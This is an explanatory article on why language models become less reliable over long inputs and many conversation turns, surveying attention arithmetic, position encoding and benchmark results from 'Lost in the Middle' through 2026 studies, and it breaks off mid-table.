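# Why language models become less reliable over long contexts and many conversation turns

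## What a language model reads as a conversation grows

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that answers a question correctly from a short prompt will sometimes get it wrong when the prompt is long, or when the user supplies the details over several messages. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems with different experiments, although the problems may share causes and people often treat them as one.

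First, a model can miss a fact in a long document. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and a stack of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models were most accurate when that passage was near the beginning or end of the stack, and least accurate when it was in the middle.

The second failure can occur without a long document. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) includes a chat between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a simulated user who asks for the total calories in "Andrew's pastries" before saying what Andrew baked. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and gives each a calorie count instead of asking what he made. Over the next five messages,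 the user explains that there are 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The correct total is 85,000. In the fourth turn, the model is still revising the croissant it invented. In the sixth, it lists the muffins as "Type F", after the four types it made up, and answers 45,000, which counts only the muffins.

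### Tokens, the context window and the transcript

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, each often a word or part of one, before a language model processes it. Different models' tokenizers can split the same text differently. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that the same four-digit number takes three tokens in the Llama and OLMo models and five in Qwen and SmolLM2, so 32,000 tokens is not quite the same amount of text for every model.

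A model's context is everything it reads before producing its next token, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can accept at once. The standard GPT-3.5-Turbo that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. The window also has to hold the model's own output. The same page warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, and it uses the informal name "context rot" for this decline, whatever its cause.

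A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next. Programs call Claude through an interface that Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* describes as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the whole conversation every time. In the guide's example, a two-word greeting makes an input of 12 tokens. Claude returns the greeting, the user asks one short question, and the second input is 30 tokens because it includes the first greeting and the reply. Some services store the conversation on their own servers, so the caller doesn't have to resend it, but the model still reads just as much. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the company still bills all earlier tokens in a stored chain as input.

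So the model reads its own earlier replies as text. Anthropic even lets developers write earlier assistant messages that Claude never produced. A guess from turn one is part of the input at turn two, labelled as the assistant's but otherwise like the rest of the transcript, which is how the croissant was still there to revise in turn four.

The context can also differ from the transcript on the user's screen. Many recent models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before giving the final answer. Anthropic's interface removes these tokens from earlier turns for its older models. For most newer ones it keeps them, and they take up space in the window. Chat applications may drop the oldest messages when the window fills. Compaction replaces them with a summary instead.

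### Attention and the share left for the evidence

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token using information from other tokens. It computes a "query" vector from the token being updated, and a "key" and a "value" vector from every token it can attend to. It then scores each key against the query. *FocuSFT* (2026) writes this score as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of their dimension. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the average of the values, using these weights. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, with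 different learned queries and keys.

Now take one head, and suppose that one token carries the evidence, the part of the input that contains what the answer needs. Its share is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s\** is the score of the evidence and the *s_j* are the scores of all the other tokens. Every added token enlarges the denominator, since *e* to any power is positive. How much it enlarges it depends on the score.

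Suppose the evidence scores 8 and every filler token (text added only to lengthen the input) scores 0. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981 and *e*⁰ is 1, the evidence weighs as much as 2,981 filler tokens. Suppose some inputs also contain rivals, tokens from competing statements that score 8 as well.

| What surrounds the evidence | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 75% |
| 32,000 filler tokens | 8.5% |
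| 1,000 filler tokens and 1 rival | 43% |
| 1,000 filler tokens and 10 rivals | 8.8% |

Adding ten rivals here lowers the share about as much as adding 31,000 tokens of filler. The first rival causes the largest drop, from 75% to 43%. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) derives the same pattern more generally, using "hard" distractors, whose scores are close to the evidence's, and "weaker" ones, whose scores are far lower. The first few percent of hard distractors cause most of the loss.

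The same arithmetic applies to an instruction at the top of a chat. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) analyses the simplest case. If all attention scores follow the same distribution, an opening passage's expected share of attention equals its fraction of the total length. A 100-token opening would then get 10% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000. The model's own output counts towards the context length too.

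In real models, the gap between scores need not be 8. With a gap of 12, the evidence would keep about 84% among 32,000 filler tokens. Some designs widen the gap as the input grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one that multiplies all scores by a constant times the logarithm of the number of items in the softmax. This helps against filler but not against a rival with the same score as the evidence, because the two scores stay equal. With ten such rivals, the evidence still gets at most one eleventh.

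A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily change the answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can learn values for irrelevant tokens that add nothing to the weighted average, and a later normalisation step can then restore the size of what remains. Liu's measurements suggest that real models can tolerate some loss of attention. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced accuracy on a simple lookup task. But across five small models, competing statements cut the share of attention on the evidence from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, and accuracy fell too. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the strong correlation in these small models doesn't prove that lost attention causes the errors.

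### Order and depth

The formula does not depend on a token's position, so something else must cause the U-shaped curve. Three parts of the transformer could be responsible.

One is the causal mask, which in the models behind chatbots lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token of the context is therefore visible to every token after it, while the last is visible only to itself. The question also can't influence how the layers process a passage that comes before it. *FocuSFT* connects the visibility of the opening tokens with "attention sinks": a head's attention shares must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens.

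Position encoding supplies the rest of the information about order. Without it, the attention score between two tokens would depend on their content but not on the distance between them. Rotary encoding rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, which makes the score depend on distance. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance. Liu and colleagues tested a model of each type. With either scheme, a model has to handle distances that were rare or absent in training. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a possible failure in which two far-apart positions contribute almost the same amount to the score, so an attention head may be unable to distinguish the evidence from a distractor.

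The last candidate is the residual connection. Each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so a token's own content reaches later layers even when attention adds little from other tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), this running sum can grow with depth, so that an early layer contributes a shrinking fraction of what later layers receive. The effect does not depend on the length of the input, but it may hurt long inputs more because information from far back usually enters in the early layers.

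### Why the same conversation can end differently

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software should always take the most likely one.

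One different token can change the rest of a reply, and in a conversation the change carries into later turns, because the reply becomes input and the user's next message responds to it. Laban and colleagues measured this by running the same instructions many times and taking the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. For GPT-4o at temperature zero, the gap was 2.8 points when the whole request was in one prompt and 29.7 points when the request arrived in pieces, with the simulated user also at temperature zero. In practice, temperature zero does not remove every source of variation. A single transcript like the pastry chat can therefore show that a failure happens, but measuring how often it happens requires repeated runs.

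### Finding and using, length and turns

When a model gets a long-context question wrong, it may have failed to find the evidence, or it may have found it and failed to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second failure. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model restates the problem and works out that x2 is 100, but then concludes that it cannot determine x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

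They also tested the difference on 1,000 exam questions that they had stretched to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B recited the relevant text without error for 970 of them, yet its accuracy on the questions dropped by 24.2%. The recitation was a separate request, however, so it proves that the model could retrieve the text when told to, which is slightly weaker than proving that it used the text while answering. The pastry chat looks similar because the model had correctly computed the rolls in turn five and the muffins in turn six, but never added them up.

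Every turn adds tokens, so the effects of length and turns are easy to confuse, but experiments can separate them. Liu and colleagues used long inputs and a single turn. Laban and colleagues used many turns and kept the contexts short, typically within 8,000 tokens for five of their six tasks. They still found an average drop of 39%, which very long inputs cannot explain. Unlike filler, a turn requires the model to reply before it has all the information, and any assumptions in that reply stay in the context. Those assumptions may act as competing statements, as described by the softmax formula, but the formula alone is not enough to determine whether they do.

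### The kinds of evidence

In a controlled experiment, such as moving one passage through a stack or adding 25,000 spaces, the researcher changes one thing and can attribute the drop in accuracy to it, but the task is artificial. Tests on real books or collections of documents are closer to what people do with models, but longer documents usually also contain more competing material, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. By analyzing the mask, the residual connections and the position encoding mathematically, researchers can prove that a bias must arise in a simplified transformer. They still have to measure a trained model to find out whether it has the bias for the same reason.

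Researchers can simulate conversations to run the same task hundreds of times, both in one prompt and split across several turns. Laban and colleagues call their simulation a stress test, not a direct measurement of how models behave with real users. Training experiments change the model instead of the input. If further training removes a failure without changing the architecture, the architecture did not make that failure inevitable. Trials of remedies can help people get better answers, but they are weaker evidence about causes because opening a new chat with all the requirements in one prompt removes the model's earlier guesses and shortens the context at the same time. Only records of real use show how often people run into these problems outside the laboratory, but they are also the hardest to interpret because people who have long conversations may have brought harder tasks to begin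 with.

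## Experiments that move a fact to different places in the text

Liu and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment so that they could move the answer within the prompt without changing the rest. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer. The prompt listed this paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 other passages and ended with the question. A search program picked the other passages by taking those it rated most relevant to the question and leaving out any that contained the answer. For example, a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics came with a passage on Maria Goeppert Mayer, a later laureate.

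Each passage was at most about 100 tokens long, and a prompt with 20 passages was roughly 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A reply counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers. The table shows the percentage of correct replies with 20 passages, by the position of the passage that contained the answer. The last two columns show the results when the model was given no passages and had to answer from memory, and when it was given only the passage that contained the answer.

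| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from these curves, though newer models have long since replaced these four. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, and recovered about nine points when it moved to the last. With the answer in the tenth or fifteenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages. With 30 passages, the accuracy of the version with a 16,000-token window fell to 50.5%, compared with 56.0% when it answered from memory, without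 any passages.

None of the other models did worse with the passages than when answering from memory. Even with the fact in its worst position, MPT-30B-Instruct scored 20 points higher than it did from memory. The U-shaped curve is also much shallower for MPT and Claude, whose best and worst scores are less than five points apart. LongChat's curve is hardly a U, since it does better mainly when the fact is at the start.

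Position explains only part of the loss. Even with the answer in the best place, the four models scored 12.5 to 25.6 points lower than when they were given only the answer passage. A larger context window didn't help. Wherever the prompt fit both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other.

Liu and colleagues also tested more mundane explanations. Models might give more weight to the top of the list because they have learned that search results come in order of relevance. When the researchers shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, the curve became a little flatter but kept its shape. When they replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose at every position but the dip remained. GPT-4, which they ran on only 500 of the questions to save money, was more accurate than the other models but had the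 same dip.

Their other task used almost no natural language. The prompt was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the requested pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, a prompt of about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a 16,000-token context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. With 140 pairs, when the requested pair was at the start of the list, LongChat tended to write code to look up the identifier instead of returning it.

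### What the follow-up tests ruled out

All of these models use the causal mask. An encoder-decoder model processes its input with an encoder without this mask, so each passage can be interpreted using the passages that follow. Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model, was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. On prompts within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer prompts, its accuracy also followed a U-shape. Flan-T5-XXL, which Google had trained on sequences of 512 tokens, behaved similarly.

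So a U-shape can appear in a model whose encoder has no causal mask, once the input is longer than anything in training. The flat curve on short prompts is only limited evidence that architecture matters, because the Flan models were also trained differently from GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

To work around the mask in the other models, Liu and colleagues put the question before the passages as well as after them. This nearly solved the identifier task. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) went from 45.6% at its worst position to a perfect score. On the Wikipedia questions, accuracy rose slightly when the answer was at the start and fell slightly elsewhere. So seeing the question too late can explain the failed lookups, but not the U-shaped accuracy on questions about documents. Presumably a model that knows the identifier in advance only has to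 spot a repeated string, while choosing among 20 related passages still requires some understanding of each.

The U-shape also appeared without instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers show a model many examples of requests and good responses. Tuning was a possible cause because the instructions in these examples usually come first, which might teach the model to favour the start of its input. But MPT-30B, the version without this stage, had a gap of nearly 10 points between best and worst, compared with about 4 after tuning. In Meta's Llama-2 family, fine-tuning halved a 20-point gap in the 13-billion-parameter model and changed little in the 70-billion one. The smallest Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only the end of the input, with or without tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had not found an advantage for the start because their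 models were too small to have it.

Instruction tuning therefore didn't create the bias in these models. The remaining possible sources are the earlier training on ordinary text and the architecture, which are also used to explain the U-shape in the mathematical theories.

Liu and colleagues also tested a more ordinary use, in which a search program supplies passages that may not contain the answer. The answer was among the passages more often when the program retrieved 50 instead of 20, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points and Claude-1.3's by about 1. They recommended moving the passages most likely to contain the answer towards the start, or retrieving fewer passages.

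### Needle tests

The needle-in-a-haystack test, a simpler way to test the effect of position, became popular in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only that sentence answers. Repeating this at different depths and text lengths gives a grid of scores. Greg Kamradt published the best-known version that year, and a suite called RULER later added more kinds of needles and other synthetic tasks.

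Many models came to score close to 100% on the simple version, but this showed little more than that they could find a sentence at any depth. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test on whole novels, lists some of the reasons. The needle is short, so the simple version can't cover evidence that stretches over many pages. The needle also stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. And the task is too artificial to be a good guide to real tasks.

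This problem was already visible in the 2023 results. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at looking up identifiers in 15,000 tokens, but it scored at least 16 points lower on questions when given 3,000 tokens of Wikipedia passages than when given the right passage alone. The other passages acted as competing statements because they resembled the evidence. A random identifier doesn't closely resemble the others in its list, nor does a needle about sandwiches resemble the essays about software around it.

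### Facts that share no words with the question

In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the sentence by matching words. *NoLiMa* (2025) uses questions and needles that share as few words as possible and are linked by common sense or knowledge of the world. In an invented example, the text might mention that Anna lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. Recognising the sentence as relevant requires knowing that the tower is in Paris. *NoLiMa* tested 12 models with claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

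This is still hard for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two of Alibaba's Qwen models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task, QA-1, at the same context lengths.

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
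| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Both models lose about a tenth of their QA-1 score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half of its score and Qwen3-4B loses nearly all of it. The tasks differ in more than their wording, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shared words. The attention formula suggests they should matter, though, because without a shared word the needle's attention score is probably closer to the filler's, and added filler then takes more attention away from the needle.

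The same paper proposes adjusting the models' rotary position encoding to suit the question. This raises Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32,000. Position encoding therefore seems to be part of the problem, although the adjusted model still loses about half its score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Several needles that look alike

Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR) makes the search harder by using near-copies of the needle. The model receives a long, pre-written conversation in which a user has asked for similar things several times, and it has to reproduce one particular reply. *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page on the test-score site LLM Stats, gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model replies only once, at the end, so MRCR tests recall from a long text rather than the effect of taking part in many turns. In the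 version that laboratories now quote, MRCR v2 with eight needles, the model has to tell apart eight similar items.

Scores on MRCR have risen very quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a million tokens, 36.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 24.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The trade publication Research & Development World gave Gemini 26.3% and noted that Anthropic measured the 76% itself. It also warned that older MRCR scores are hard to compare with those on the eight-needle version.

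Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's current flagship, had these results:

| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI measured these scores itself, and each is the model's best across all effort settings. The leaderboard page *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* lists 98.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in the longer range, but that figure is second-hand.

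Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, took the Astra scores as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long contexts. That seems fair for this task. OpenAI reports the scores by length and not by position, but an average of 100.0% rules out a weak spot in the middle, while an average of 96.3% allows a small one. If the test drew on all depths equally and every error fell within one eighth of them, accuracy there would be only about 70%. MRCR also lets the model match words, since a request for the second poem about tapirs names the poem's topic, and the main difficulty is telling the copies apart. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model would do as well on questions like NoLiMa's, and the long-context part of OpenAI's table contains no other test.

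Other companies publish less. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the main results tables for four recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1). They looked for seven families of long-context tests, including needle tests and RULER, and found none. All four tables led with coding and tool-use tasks, which may well need long contexts but don't measure whether accuracy depends on where a fact appears in the text.

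### Position in current models

The U-shape that Liu and colleagues found still appears on the same task in 2026, but it has become small in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 passages and the same five positions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions when it answered without extended reasoning.

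| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The newer models no longer show the 22-point gap of GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten of the 500 questions asked at each position, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores. But most of the curves still have the familiar shape, which suggests that chance isn't the only cause. The curves of the two DeepSeek models became even flatter with reasoning switched on.

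The comparison with 2023 is inexact because Li and colleagues filled the prompt with random passages from their dataset instead of closely related search results. Random passages also raised accuracy in the original study but didn't remove the dip, so they may explain some of the improvement but probably not most of it.

The effect remains large in smaller and older models. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports that Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 62.8% when the answer is in the first of 20 documents and 51.3% when it is in the fifteenth. The paper recommends judging a model by its score at its worst position, since a user can't know where a search program will put the relevant document.

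Position bias doesn't always follow a U shape. Li and colleagues also fixed the correct option of multiple-choice questions at A, B, C or D. The first option generally had the advantage, and Qwen3-1.7B, after seeing five examples with answers, lost 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents in several languages, found the usual dip in the middle for tasks about single words and whole paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when they had to pick the sentence missing from a document. The paper attributes this peak to shallow cues, such as words that the sentence shares with its neighbours, rather than to a better understanding of the middle.

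Position hardly matters on some tasks. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through 16,000 tokens of text and moved them between the beginning, middle and end. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded about equally safely wherever the pieces were. But the test measures whether the model declines the request, and a model could miss a piece without its answer becoming less safe.

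Zhang and colleagues found the largest position effects in recent models when they moved the problem itself. They placed a school-level maths problem either in the middle or at the end of the prompt and filled the rest with other maths problems, either with worked solutions or without answers. The table gives the accuracy of the four newer models with 8,000 tokens. In the last column, the problem appears both in the middle and at the end.

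| Model | Solved problems: end | Solved: middle | Unanswered problems: end | Unanswered: middle | Unanswered: middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 78% | 98% |

The target's position barely affected three of the four newer models when the surrounding problems were solved, even at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, dropped by 32 points at that length, while its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash, dropped by 88, from 96% to 8%. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four newer models lost at least 16 points in the middle at every length tested. Three of the four had reasoning switched on, so the near-immunity to position that Li and colleagues found in reasoning models doesn't extend to this task. Each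 score is based on only 50 problems and could be off by up to 14 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but an error of that size can't explain a fall from 100% to 44%.

It is less clear whether this is the same failure as in 2023. The models could solve the problem when a copy of it was placed at the end, so the maths wasn't too hard for them. For the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. When the filler was unrelated prose, four of those five models showed no clear effect of position, but Qwen2.5-7B still lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

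The models seem to have mostly answered the wrong question, an easy mistake when a prompt contains dozens of unanswered questions and the intended one isn't last. Zhang and colleagues concede that interference from the other questions might describe the result better than sensitivity to position. They also never put the intended question at the start, so their results can show an advantage for the end of the prompt but not a U-shaped curve.

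## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

To test the effect of input length, researchers take a problem a model can already solve, add text the solution doesn't need, and ask the same question again. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) did this in *Same Task, More Tokens* with true-or-false questions that each depend on two sentences. For example, the model might be told that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, then asked whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Other questions were about whether a person was in a room with a certain feature, such as a marble floor, or whether a rule and two facts implied a conclusion.

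"Same Task, More Tokens" tested five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on true-or-false problems that each depended on two key sentences. It used 100 problems for each of three reasoning tasks and lengthened them from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. The models' average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Guessing would score 0.5, so their lead over guessing fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Some of the errors were failures to find the evidence. On longer prompts, the models more often replied that they didn't have enough information, and when they reasoned step by step, they more often left out one of the key sentences.

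Padding with text from books mostly hurt accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from other problems of the same kind, which look more like the evidence. Levy and colleagues had not expected this. (They had excluded paragraphs that mentioned the same people or things, so the similar text never contradicted the evidence.) Accuracy fell even when the padding was only more copies of the two key paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less this way. Difficulty finding the evidence and diluted attention are unlikely to explain this drop, because each copy adds to the evidence's total share in the softmax formula. Part of the cause may be that a text repeating the same two paragraphs a dozen times is unlike most training data.

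Chroma's *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its title became the common name for the decline. Chroma, which Troynikov and Huber cofounded, sells software that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, so it stands to gain if people think long prompts are unreliable. The researchers published their code, so others can check the results, but they report most scores only in charts.

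Most of their tests used a needle, a sentence in a long text that the model had to find to answer a question. In one, the needle said that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and the model had to say what the tip was. Adding one similar sentence, such as one about a college professor's tip, lowered scores. Adding four lowered them further, although a careful reader could have ruled out all four, and the drop grew with the length of the text. The depth of the needle made no notable difference, but the order of the surrounding sentences did. All 18 models scored higher when the researchers shuffled these sentences without changing the length, so the order of filler can affect scores even when the filler has nothing to do with the question.

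The researchers also asked the models 306 questions about past chats. Every model did much better with only the relevant messages, about 300 tokens, than with the full chat history, which averaged 113,000 tokens. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that it didn't include the dates. As Hong and colleagues point out, a model given the full history has to search as well as reason, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

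### Problems that the model can recite

Du and colleagues tried to remove the need to search for the evidence. They put it at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with Paul Graham essays in between. In one of their four tasks, which they designed themselves, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them. The other tasks came from standard tests of school-level maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). For the maths problems, the evidence included worked steps towards the answer.

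In separate runs, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and they got no credit if anything differed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and of perfect recitations, first without filler and then with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Model and task | Correct, no filler | Correct, 30K | Recited, no filler | Recited, 30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
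| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral-7B, sums | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 70.6 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |
| Mistral-7B, exam questions | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

Mistral recited the 50 values and the question perfectly 99% of the time, yet it got only 2% of the sums right. Llama couldn't recite 30 of the 1,000 exam questions, which could explain at most three points of its drop on them. Failed recitation more plausibly explains Mistral's exam results, and 30,000 tokens is also close to the limit of its 32,000-token window. But much of the decline occurred at shorter lengths. With 7,500 tokens, Llama's score on the sums had already dropped by 59 points, while its recitation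 score had dropped by 8.

The exam prompt required the model to give only the number of the correct option, with no reasoning first. A model can recite a passage by looking up one token at a time, but to answer a question about it immediately, it has to combine information from the whole passage in a single step. The exam result may therefore apply more to immediate answers than to long contexts in general. The results on the sums are harder to explain this way, because the prompt for those included an instruction to think step by step.

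### Spaces and masked text

Irrelevant essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. Then they moved the spaces in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right next to the question. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle but masked it so that no token could attend to it. The model then reads the same tokens as in the short prompt, but their position numbers jump by 30,000 between the evidence and the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

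| Model and task | Essays | Spaces in the middle | Spaces before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
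| Mistral-7B, maths | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, exam questions | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, programming | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction. The losses are large. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to produce losses in all 32 comparisons.

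Essay filler did more harm than spaces on every task, so the content of the filler matters. The distance between the evidence and the question also seems to matter, since moving the evidence next to the question more than halved Llama's loss on the sums. Llama's loss on the exam questions hardly depended on the type of filler or the distance.

In the last column, masking did more harm than visible spaces on all four of Llama's tasks, and the loss on the maths problems was nearly three times as large. If masking only removed the remaining distraction, it should do no more harm than the spaces, so it must do some damage of its own.

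This damage seems to come from the jump in positions between the evidence and the question. Both models use rotary position encoding, so only the distances between tokens matter. If the masked filler came before both the evidence and the question, the distances between the relevant tokens would be the same as in the short prompt, and the answer would be roughly the same too. The masked condition therefore tests the effect of that jump. Du and colleagues link their results to earlier work in which the proposed cause is a bias towards the positions that models see most in training.

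### Larger models and a doubtful row

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models with spaces between the evidence and the question. These models lost much less, with one large exception. The table again gives the change in percentage points with 30,000 tokens.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| Maths | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| Exam questions | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
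| Programming | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

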